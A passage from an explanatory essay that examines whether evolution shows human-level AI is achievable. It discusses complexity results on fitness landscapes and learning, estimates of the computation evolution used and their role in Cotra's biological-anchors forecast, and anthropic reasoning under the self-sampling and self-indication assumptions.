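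No such assumption is needed if the landscape can have any shape. *The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* cites a proof that finding a local peak among designs with n on-off parts takes about 2^(n/2) × √n tests in the worst case, or about 10^16 for n = 100. Finding the highest peak takes about 2^(n−1) tests, or 6 × 10^29 for the same n, although the paper calls this bound too pessimistic.

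These results matter less for intelligence than they may seem to, because nothing suggests that the human brain is a peak. Evolution only had to reach a design that was good enough, and a population can improve for a very long time without reaching a peak. Kaznatcheev himself thought hard landscapes could explain why evolution never seems to run out of improvements. However, his single-peak landscapes complicate the Non-hard Intelligence scenario, because it requires a path to human-level intelligence that is reasonably short, not just smooth.

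### The claim that human-like AI is intractable

Valiant suggested treating the construction of human-level systems as a learning task that covers what evolution learned as well as what individuals learn. The cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) deny that learning could achieve this. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, they claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

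Their argument gives an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, idealised conditions. She can draw examples of situations paired with human behaviour from a distribution D. She must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that does slightly better than random choice:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s. If there are two options and only one is human-like, A has to choose it more than half the time. A's advantage over chance, ε(n), can shrink as situations become more complex, but only polynomially. Ingenia's method may fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than polynomially. This problem is called AI-by-Learning, and the result about it is called the Ingenia Theorem.

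The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara's work of 2022 showed to be intractable. It supplies strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and guarantees that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to determine which. The argument runs as follows:

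1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run Ingenia's method on these examples, and test the resulting program on new ones.
4. If the program beats chance, a perfect predictor exists. If repeated attempts all fail, none does.
5. Ingenia's method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, so no such method exists.

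### Guerzhoy's objection

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy rejects the second step in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He points out that the first step supposes a method that learns from human behaviour, but the second applies it to data that may look nothing like human behaviour. A method that works on the first kind of data could fail on the second. If Ingenia's method has to work on arbitrary data, the theorem only shows that some functions are hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

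To show that something is wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces "human-like cognition" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so learning to classify those images should be intractable too, but researchers have trained networks to do it since 2012. The proof would even apply to sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint.

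Van Rooij and colleagues require that an efficient process be able to generate the examples, so the data can't be completely arbitrary. Guerzhoy replies that this condition excludes too little, because it allows labels produced by a cryptographic hash function, whose output looks random. Human behaviour is much more regular. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess.

One way to repair the proof would be to find some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. For example, people can follow a scrambling procedure with pen and paper, and a learner who saw only the results could not reproduce them. But the learner might also see the intermediate steps, or already have a program for the procedure. Any repair would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others, because a good bias can make a task easy even if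 it is too hard for a blind search. Neerlandistiek, an online journal of Dutch studies, reported on a talk by van Rooij in 2024 and described the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", which leaves open the possibility that a good bias would make the task easier.

Guerzhoy's objection shows that the theorem fails as a proof about human cognition. He says that the structure of human behaviour might still turn out to be either tractable or intractable to learn. Later cognitive science papers still cite the theorem as showing that AI systems cannot scale up to human cognition, but citing it does not supply the missing premise about human data.

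### How could evolution have managed it?

If human-like cognition is intractable to find, evolution's success needs an explanation. Rich, van Rooij and colleagues had already examined a related question. Some theories in cognitive science hold that people decide quickly because evolution equipped them with simple rules of thumb or specialised mental modules. On these theories, evolution had already done the difficult work of finding those rules and modules.

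To find out how difficult that work is, Rich and colleagues defined a problem in which evolution receives a set of situations, the possible actions and the value of each action, and must find a cognitive architecture of a certain type that performs well enough on average. They proved that the problem is NP-hard for the rules of thumb, the modules and a third theory based on economical use of mental resources. Lowering the standard from "best" to "good enough" does not change the general result.

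The problem is tractable if the mind can examine every option and pick the best, because evolution can then supply the same short program in every environment. But that program is far too slow to use in life, because the difficult computation has moved from evolution back to the mind. Rich and colleagues add that random mutation and cultural evolution do not avoid the limit, since randomised processes cannot reliably solve problems that no efficient computation can solve.

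But their theorem is about reliably solving every case of the problem, and evolution dealt only with the cases that arose on Earth. Guerzhoy makes the same point with SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. SAT is easy when each condition involves at most two variables, so its NP-hardness in general doesn't imply that any particular example is hard.

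This answer removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why Earth's case was manageable, since a single case can still be as hard as guessing an encryption key. It helps that evolution, unlike someone guessing a key, had no fixed target. AI-by-Learning requires a program to reproduce human behaviour, whereas evolution could have kept any design that worked. Human-level software also only has to match human performance, so many programs that behave quite differently from people may qualify.

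A fuller explanation is that evolution searched an easy fitness landscape. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) calculates how much such a landscape can shorten the search, using a model in which a sequence must acquire L correct letters. Blind search takes b^L steps on average for an alphabet of b letters. If selection preserves each correct letter, and a given wrong letter has a chance p of being corrected in each generation, the search takes L/p − (L − 1) generations when the letters must be corrected in a fixed order, and about (ln L + 0.58)/p when they can be corrected in any order. The table uses a four-letter alphabet and p = 1/400.

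| Letters to correct | Blind search | One fixed order | Any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 million | about 4,000 | about 1,200 |
| 100 | about 10^60 | about 40,000 | about 2,100 |
| 1,000 | about 10^602 | about 400,000 | about 3,000 |

Even one viable path makes the search fast if every step along it is an improvement. Rich and colleagues likewise suggest that the world may be "friendly" to both cognition and evolution, in that it tends to present solvable tasks. They admit that this is not yet an explanation, and the suggestion comes close to restating the non-hardness premise.

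If evolution followed an easy path to intelligence, Valiant's work counts against the claim that learning is intractable. He proved that everything evolvable in his sense is also learnable from examples. Engineers with suitable examples could therefore learn, in polynomial time, whatever evolution acquired at each stage. Obtaining the examples may be harder, since they would have to cover knowledge our ancestors accumulated over billions of years.

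The remaining possibility is that evolution was lucky. Intractability theorems rule out methods that succeed reliably, but a random search can still find the answer early by chance. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that this remains very unlikely even with a polynomial number of searches. But the Hard Intelligence scenario involves far more planets than the number of searches their theorem covers, so one success would be unsurprising. The inhabitants of that planet could not use a worst-case theorem to work out whether their planet was typical.

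Like the no-free-lunch theorems, a worst-case theorem implies that a single search is likely to succeed only if its landscape has some helpful structure, but it doesn't give the probability that the structure exists. Worst-case theorems also describe how effort grows as problems get larger. Evolution worked on organisms of particular sizes for a limited time, so a forecaster can't use these theorems to calculate how many trials the search would take.

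## How much computation did evolution use?

The most widely used estimate is that all animal nervous systems in evolutionary history up to humans together performed about 10^41 FLOP. Other published estimates run from about 10^37 to 10^60. They differ partly over biology, but mostly over what a rerun of evolution would have to include. The number matters for the argument from evolutionary algorithms because one of its premises is that people will soon have enough computing power for a rerun. Forecasters also use such a figure, called an evolution anchor, to estimate or bound the computation needed to build AI.

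### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

A genetic algorithm has to test every candidate design, and the tests usually take more computation than any other step. Shulman and Bostrom reasoned that a test of intelligence would probably involve simulating a brain as it develops, learns and acts, so they counted neurons instead of organisms. They counted only over the last billion years, since nervous systems are younger than that. This leaves out bacteria and other single-celled prokaryotes, of which about 5 × 10^30 are alive today.

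Insects supply most of the neurons in Shulman and Bostrom's count. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, the total would be 10^24. This estimate is deliberately high, because many small insects have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied it by ten to allow for crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Humans hardly affect the total, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in all.

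The next input is the cost of simulating one neuron for one second, which depends on how much detail the simulation includes. To replay a billion years in a single year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life did:

speed = 10^25 neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9

| Type of simulation | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year replay | Total over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
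| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 FLOP |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^44 FLOP |
| Electrically realistic neuron (Hodgkin-Huxley model) | 1.2 million | 10^40 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^47 FLOP |
| Realistic neuron divided into many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP |

Shulman and Bostrom report a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top of the range matches their inputs, but the bottom is a thousand times lower than those inputs imply. To get 10^31, simulating each neuron would have to take a thousandth of a FLOP/s, or about one operation every 17 minutes. They don't explain the difference, so it may be an arithmetic error.

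The correction strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that even another century of hardware progress at the same pace would not close the gap. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add 15 orders of magnitude and reach 10^31 FLOP/s. Their conclusion holds if the range starts at 10^34, but it would be doubtful at the lowest figure they published.

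### Converting a speed into a total

Shulman and Bostrom's published figures are computing speeds, while most later estimates are total amounts of computation. The two can be compared only after multiplying the speed by the time the computation runs.

A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so a computer running at 10^34 FLOP/s for a year performs 3 × 10^41 FLOP. Performing 10^41 FLOP in a year would require a speed of 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s. Totals are easier to compare than speeds because the choice of one year is arbitrary. A ten-year replay of evolution would need a tenth of the speed but the same total.

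When both estimates are expressed as totals, 10^41 falls slightly below the bottom of the corrected range. Comparing only the exponents would place it near the top of the range, which runs from 10^31 to 10^44 before the conversion.

### Cotra's estimate

The figure of 10^41 comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which Cotra wrote as a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She defined TAI, or transformative AI, as software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. This differs slightly from human-level AI, but she treats the computation behind human intelligence as a guide to both.

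Her calculation multiplies three numbers:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra measured time from when animals split from other complex-celled life, about 600 million years ago. That is 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16. For the number of animals, she used a middling estimate of how many nematodes (tiny worms) are alive at any moment. The true number is somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22, so this input alone could change the total by a factor of ten either way. The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 connections between neurons, so 10^4 FLOP/s allows roughly one operation per connection per second.

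Cotra based her estimate on nematodes, which together perform about 10^25 FLOP every second. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform nearly as much, about 7 × 10^24 FLOP every second. But the human population was far smaller for almost all of our history, whereas the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same. She therefore concluded that the average over the whole period was close to the nematode figure. At that rate, the roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP that researchers think went into training GPT-4 equals about two seconds of evolution.

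Cotra's total is close to the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, but partly by coincidence. A nematode has about 300 neurons, so she in effect counted 3 × 10^23 neurons at about 30 FLOP/s each. Shulman and Bostrom counted about 30 times as many neurons, but their least demanding model uses about 30 times less computation per neuron, so the two differences roughly cancel. Using their "very simple" neuron model instead would raise the total to 3 × 10^44 FLOP. The level of detail in the neuron model therefore affects the total much more than the number of animals does, and we cannot determine from biology alone how much detail is enough.

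Cotra describes her typical animal as an "average ancestor", but nearly all of those worms belonged to other branches of the tree of life. Counting only the species in the direct human line would give a much smaller total. An estimate of the computation needed to produce intelligence once should include the other branches if intelligence could have evolved in them, because they were unsuccessful attempts. By the same reasoning, it might also have to include planets where intelligence never evolved, which none of these totals does.

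### The cost of the environment

Neurons respond to what an animal senses, so simulating them also requires simulating something for the animal to sense. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compares this to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Running it requires keeping track of the board as well as the neural network. He argues that rerunning evolution would likewise require simulating a world for the animals, which Cotra's total leaves out.

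Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected this and other criticisms. They report that Jennifer Lin made a similar point in her review of Cotra's work. Lin added that the simulated brains would need bodies with senses and limbs. She thought providing these might take a significant share of the computation, but gave no figure. She did not expect it to delay AI, because virtual reality is already good.

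For a sense of scale, Sempere suggested the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and Ahuja and Schmidt used a global weather simulation on a machine with a peak speed of 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, that hardware would perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10^29 for the weather simulation, both too small to noticeably change a total of 10^41.

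However, both figures are for a single world with very little in it. A weather model, for example, has no soil for a worm to burrow through and no food for it to eat. In Cotra's calculation, each animal's brain takes 10^4 FLOP/s, so spending another 10^4 FLOP/s per animal on the surroundings would double the total. If each of the 10^21 animals needed its own surroundings, and these required as much computation as a Minecraft game, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP. Simulating the environment could therefore add almost nothing to the total or make up nearly all of it, depending on how much detail each animal needs.

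The most demanding version of the objection appears in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post by the pseudonymous Meandering Moose. Selection acts on changes in DNA, so the post proposes simulating evolution at the molecular level. It assumes 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to account for other life and the environment, and assigns 1 FLOP/s to each atom. Over 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that 1 FLOP/s per atom is almost certainly too low, because atoms interact, and that the post does not justify the factor of a million.

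Shulman and Bostrom had already considered this kind of demand and thought the best environment for evolving intelligence was unlikely to be a close copy of nature. A designer could build a much simpler world that rewards abstract reasoning, and could test an animal's competence without simulating its whole life. That seems right for an engineer who wants to evolve AI with less computation, but it changes the question from how much computation evolution used to how much a well-designed imitation would use. Ahuja and Schmidt had this problem when they tried to specify the simplest world that could produce intelligence. They gave up after about 15 hours because the answer would have depended on speculation about what evolution could have managed with, rather than on what happened.

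Lin also proposed estimating how many brain designs evolution could have explored, then calculating how much computation various methods would need to search through them. Nobody has produced a number this way, partly because nobody knows how to define the set of designs. Assuming an exhaustive search would also give a bound too high to be useful, for the same reason that blind guessing cannot explain the genome.

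### Estimates based on energy

Another approach uses energy instead of counting animals. Computation takes energy, and the sun supplied nearly all the energy available to evolution, so the sunlight reaching Earth limits how much computation could have happened here.

The calculation uses the Landauer limit, the least energy a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit. The limit is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero. At 300 kelvins, roughly the temperature of Earth's surface, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. The limit applies only to computing that erases information, which includes practically all ordinary computing.

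As Ahuja and Schmidt describe it, Ege Erdil's estimate starts from the 4 × 10^24 joules that Earth takes in each year. He first used a temperature of 3 kelvins, close to that of deep space, at which this energy could pay for 10^47 bit erasures a year. He then reduced the figure in four steps:

| Reason for the reduction | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvins, not 3 | 2 |
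| Each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real physical systems use far more energy than the limit | 4 to 5 |
| Most of Earth's energy plays no part in evolution | 2 to 3 |

The reductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, which leaves 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil used 10^36, which gives 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

The last two reductions are rough judgements, although the result is usually presented as a bound. Without them, the physical limit is about 10^51 to 10^52 FLOP. The top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 4 × 10^51, is about as high. Real nervous systems cannot have performed that many operations, because they ran on a tiny part of the sunlight and were far from perfectly efficient. The figure makes sense only as the computation needed to simulate neurons in great detail on a digital computer. Ahuja and Schmidt note that simulating a process can take more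 energy than the process itself.

Ahuja and Schmidt then replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human, assuming that a joule used by a person yields at least as much computation as the average joule of sunlight. This gave upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 FLOP based on the food a person eats and 6 × 10^40 FLOP based on the energy the brain uses. Their best guesses were much lower, about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37 FLOP.

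That method alone gives a much higher result than these figures. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Earth takes in about 4 × 10^33 joules in a billion years, so converting all of it at that efficiency gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP, over three million times the published bound. The published figures must include other large reductions or a much lower estimate of how much computation the brain performs. With Erdil's allowance for unused energy, the result is between 2 × 10^44 and 2 × 10^45 FLOP, close to his own estimate.

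Still, his allowance may be too small if we want to count only nervous systems. Plants capture roughly a thousandth of the sunlight. If animals eat a tenth of what plants produce and spend a few percent of that on their nervous systems, the total falls to a little under 10^42 FLOP. This check is crude, since a worm may use energy less efficiently than a human brain, but it gives some support to Cotra's figure.

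| Estimate | Total | Speed needed for a one-year replay |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, from energy | 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP | 6 × 10^32 and 2 × 10^33 FLOP/s |
| Cotra | 10^41 FLOP | 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP | 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s |
| Erdil, from energy | 10^45 FLOP | 3 × 10^37 FLOP/s |
| Every molecule | 10^60 FLOP | 3 × 10^52 FLOP/s |

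### The anchor's role in Cotra's forecast

Cotra wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. She assigned probabilities to six hypotheses, each with its own biological comparison.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human lifetime, adjusted upwards | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
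| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

The evolution anchor is therefore a pessimistic case near the edge of the forecast. Cotra had spent less time on it than on the other anchors and doubted that it was the best comparison. She believed engineers could improve on natural selection in fairly simple ways, but she left the median at 10^41 to allow for computation she might have missed, such as simulating the DNA of early animals. She spread the probability widely around that median, with more of it on lower values.

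She gave a 10% chance that even this much computation would be too little, and thought that 25% was defensible but 50% was not. She reasoned partly that a training run of 10^41 FLOP would be almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anything affordable. Most experts had never considered an experiment on that scale, so she doubted they could be confident that it would fail. She assumed in her forecast that if it did fail, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

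All these requirements fall over time in her model because researchers find more efficient algorithms. She assumed that algorithms improve by about 30% a year, which halves the computation required roughly every two and a half years. At that rate, the evolution anchor would drop from 10^41 FLOP in 2020 to about 4 × 10^37 in 2050. Cheaper chips and larger budgets would also make bigger training runs affordable. According to Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), the combined forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

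### Karnofsky's defence of the anchor as a bound

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticisms of Cotra's method but still found it useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, and that computing power is not the only obstacle. He thinks the estimates show which dates would be surprising. On Cotra's projections, by 2100 people could afford to perform as many computations as all animals in history combined. Researchers would also have had 80 years to work on the other obstacles. Karnofsky would therefore be significantly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2100, and he put the chance of its arriving by then at two in three. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, he calls the evolution anchor a "particularly conservative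 soft upper bound".

This kind of bound assumes only that engineers need no more computation than evolution used, not that they work the way evolution did. An estimate that is too high is still a valid bound, though a less useful one, but an estimate that leaves out something necessary may be too low to be a bound. For example, it might leave out the computation needed to simulate a detailed environment, or many planets where evolution fails to produce human-level intelligence. The bound therefore depends on the non-hardness premise, which counting neurons can't establish.

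The upper bound also affects how a forecaster spreads probability below it. Suppose someone is sure that the computation needed lies between 10^23 FLOP, about the scale of the largest training runs in 2020, and the upper bound, but has no idea where, and so spreads probability evenly across the orders of magnitude. Each one gets about 5.6% if the bound is 10^41 FLOP (18 orders of magnitude) and about 2.7% if it is 10^60 FLOP (37 orders of magnitude). Raising the bound by a factor of 10^19 therefore only roughly halves the probability that the next tenfold increase will be enough.

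### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations that begins with Moravec's forecast in the 1980s that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. His main objection is that we can't infer much about the resources one process needs from what a very different process consumes. For example, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but that is no reason to expect a computer to become intelligent when it reaches 20 watts.

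Yudkowsky thought the comparison with evolution failed for the same reason. Researchers can understand a problem and solve it in ways that blind selection never could. If the two searches work so differently, the amount of computation one used is a poor guide to how much the other will need. He agreed that someone who could repeat all of evolution would eventually get intelligence. But he thought the computation required was so enormous, and depended so much on the unknown level of detail needed, that it was useless for predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

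He also objected to projecting forward from the algorithms of 2020. He thought AI advances through new kinds of methods, such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. No amount of computing power would have turned the chatbots of the 1960s into GPT-3. He expected a new method to make the estimates irrelevant long before anyone could afford the estimated computation, so he thought AI would arrive sooner than Cotra forecast.

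Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions about how people will develop AI that the report explicitly does not make. The report's computation figures were also not meant to be a complete forecast of dates. This is a good answer for the evolution anchor, because a faster route to AI does not refute an upper bound. And if Yudkowsky is right that insight makes engineers far more efficient than selection, the engineering premise becomes easier to accept.

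But Karnofsky's answer leaves much of the objection unanswered. A bound twenty orders of magnitude above current practice is compatible with almost any date, so a forecast has to depend almost entirely on other inputs. In Cotra's model, these are mainly the hypotheses about brain-sized networks and the assumed rates of progress. The evolution anchor is more useful against someone who thinks no affordable amount of computation could ever be enough, provided they accept the non-hardness premise.

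### Why the forecast came out too late

By early 2026, Cotra's median date in the 2050s looked much too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander found that she had been nearly right about spending and the price of computation, but badly wrong about algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they became about 3.0 times as efficient, according to data from the research organisation Epoch.

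Cotra had based her estimate mainly on one study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work directly on a system that did not exist yet, as many had on the image task. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold between tasks. It is slower on easy tasks like this one, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and faster at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other main part.

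Effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, was expected to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year but grew by a factor of 10.7, and this error compounds every year. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

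Alexander also found that the unusual anchors had hardly affected the result. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and a model that keeps only the brain-sized network with feedback within hours or days gives almost the same dates. The failure of the forecast is therefore very weak evidence about whether 10^41 FLOP is the right total for evolution. (Alexander's post gives this anchor as 10^45, but the figure in Cotra's report is 10^41.)

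The retrospective shows that the rate of progress can matter more than corrections to the total. The table gives how many years it would take to go from 10^23 FLOP to each total if effective compute grew at a constant rate.

| Total required | Growing 3.6 times a year | Growing 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^41 FLOP | about 32 years | about 17 years |
| 10^45 FLOP | about 40 years | about 21 years |
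| 10^60 FLOP | about 67 years | about 36 years |

Using Erdil's total instead of Cotra's adds seven years at the slower growth rate and four at the faster one. Changing the growth rate makes a 15-year difference with the total fixed at 10^41.

These are not forecasts of when anyone will be able to rerun evolution, because spending on chips and electricity cannot keep multiplying at such rates for decades. Another reason is that Epoch's figure measures progress in training neural networks, and a method that trains a language model with a third of the computation doesn't reduce the computation needed to simulate a worm. Only growth in raw computation and any savings in the simulation would help with a literal replay of evolution. The faster rate applies to the evolution anchor only if 10^41 FLOP represents the difficulty of the problem, which engineers could reduce with whatever methods they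 discover.

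## Does the fact that we exist show that intelligence is easy to evolve?

Whether our existence shows that intelligence is easy to evolve depends on which rule we use to reason about our own place in the world. Under the usual form of the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), our existence favours neither Hard nor Non-hard Intelligence. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), it favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000. Philosophers have not settled on either rule, and both have consequences that are hard to accept.

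### A sample that contains only successes

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald studied the bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat. He advised putting armour where the returning planes had no holes, because planes hit in those places had not come back. *Observer selection effects* gives this as a classic case of a sample that contains only survivors.

Shulman's talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compares intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it is not very hard. But every evolved civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however hard intelligence is to evolve.

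An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis. Any evolved civilisation will observe that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. This observation has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so it favours neither.

This calculation assumes that at least one civilisation exists. The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, notes that our existence counts against a theory on which life is rare unless the theory makes at least one intelligent observer very likely. The observable universe has roughly 10^22 stars. If each had one planet with life, and nothing existed beyond them, the chance that any civilisation evolved would be about 10^-978 under Hard Intelligence. Our existence would then be very strong evidence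 against Hard Intelligence.

The selection effect can therefore hide odds of 1 in 10^1000 only if the universe contains roughly 10^1000 planets or more. Many cosmologists think it might, and Neal says most current theories favour an infinite universe.

### Ten rooms or a thousand

Shulman and Bostrom explain the two rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows how the experiment works. You are one of these people, and you then learn that your room number is ten or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

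SSA tells you to reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which here means everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone in the class is in your position either way. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. After tails, only 1 person in 100 is. The probability of heads is therefore

(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101

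Under SIA, your existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom combine SSA and SIA into a procedure, which they call SIA for short. The procedure takes the ordinary probability of each possible world, multiplies it by the number of observers who could be you for all you can tell, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Before you see your room number, a thousand people could be you after tails and only ten after heads, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Once you know you are in one of the first ten rooms, ten people could be you in either case, and the probability of heads returns to 1/2.

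| Rule | Probability of heads before you know your room | Probability once you know it is one of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, with everyone in the reference class | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA, with only people who know they are in the first ten rooms | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The middle row shows that the answer under SSA depends on the reference class. SIA doesn't have this problem, because the size of the class cancels out. If a world contains C members of the class and D of them could be you, SSA multiplies the world's probability by D/C. SIA multiplies it by C as well, which leaves D.

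### Applying the rules to evolution

Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, every member lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so finding that it evolved on ours doesn't change the probability of Hard or Non-hard Intelligence. SSA does let us draw conclusions about traits that observers don't need in order to exist. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1% of planets like ours and that it evolves on 100% of them. Finding sonar on Earth makes the 100% hypothesis 100 times as likely as the 1% hypothesis.

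Under SIA, Non-hard Intelligence gains a factor of about 10^1000, because that many times more planets would produce observers who could be us. Hardly any evidence could outweigh this. If everything else we knew favored Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to 1, Non-hard Intelligence would still be favored by 10^976 to 1. Shulman and Bostrom remark that a believer in SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

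Shulman calls this "almost an a priori argument" because it outweighs nearly any starting opinion, regardless of the fossil or biological evidence. If SIA is right, it strongly supports the non-hardness premise, and the evolutionary argument needs little evidence from evolutionary history.

### Reasons for accepting SIA

Some everyday reasoning resembles SIA. In one of Shulman's examples, a radio show tosses a coin and calls one random telephone number if it lands heads or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. A critic can reply that the cases differ because the listeners exist whether or not they are called, while people don't exist before they are born on some planet.

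A better-known case is Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, wake her on Monday and put her back to sleep. If a fair coin lands tails, they also give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? Reasoning like SIA's gives 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of the awakenings would follow heads. SSA without SIA gives 1/2.

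Suppose that at each awakening someone offers Beauty a bet that pays her $2 if the coin landed tails and costs her $3 if it landed heads. If she thinks the probability of heads is 1/2, she expects to lose 50 cents and refuses. If she thinks it is 1/3, she expects to gain about 33 cents and accepts. Accepting every time is profitable on average, because she wins $4 over two awakenings if the coin landed tails and loses $3 at her only awakening if it landed heads.

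Neal finds the arguments for 1/3 conclusive. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković reviewed several arguments for SIA itself and judged them all flawed or inconclusive.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is that it would let a philosopher settle a question in physics without any experiment. In Neal's version, two cosmological theories fit the evidence equally well, but one predicts about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that the first theory is a trillion times more likely. If an experiment then contradicts that theory, the philosopher still believes it, because the chance that the experiment was fraudulent or botched is far greater than one in a trillion.

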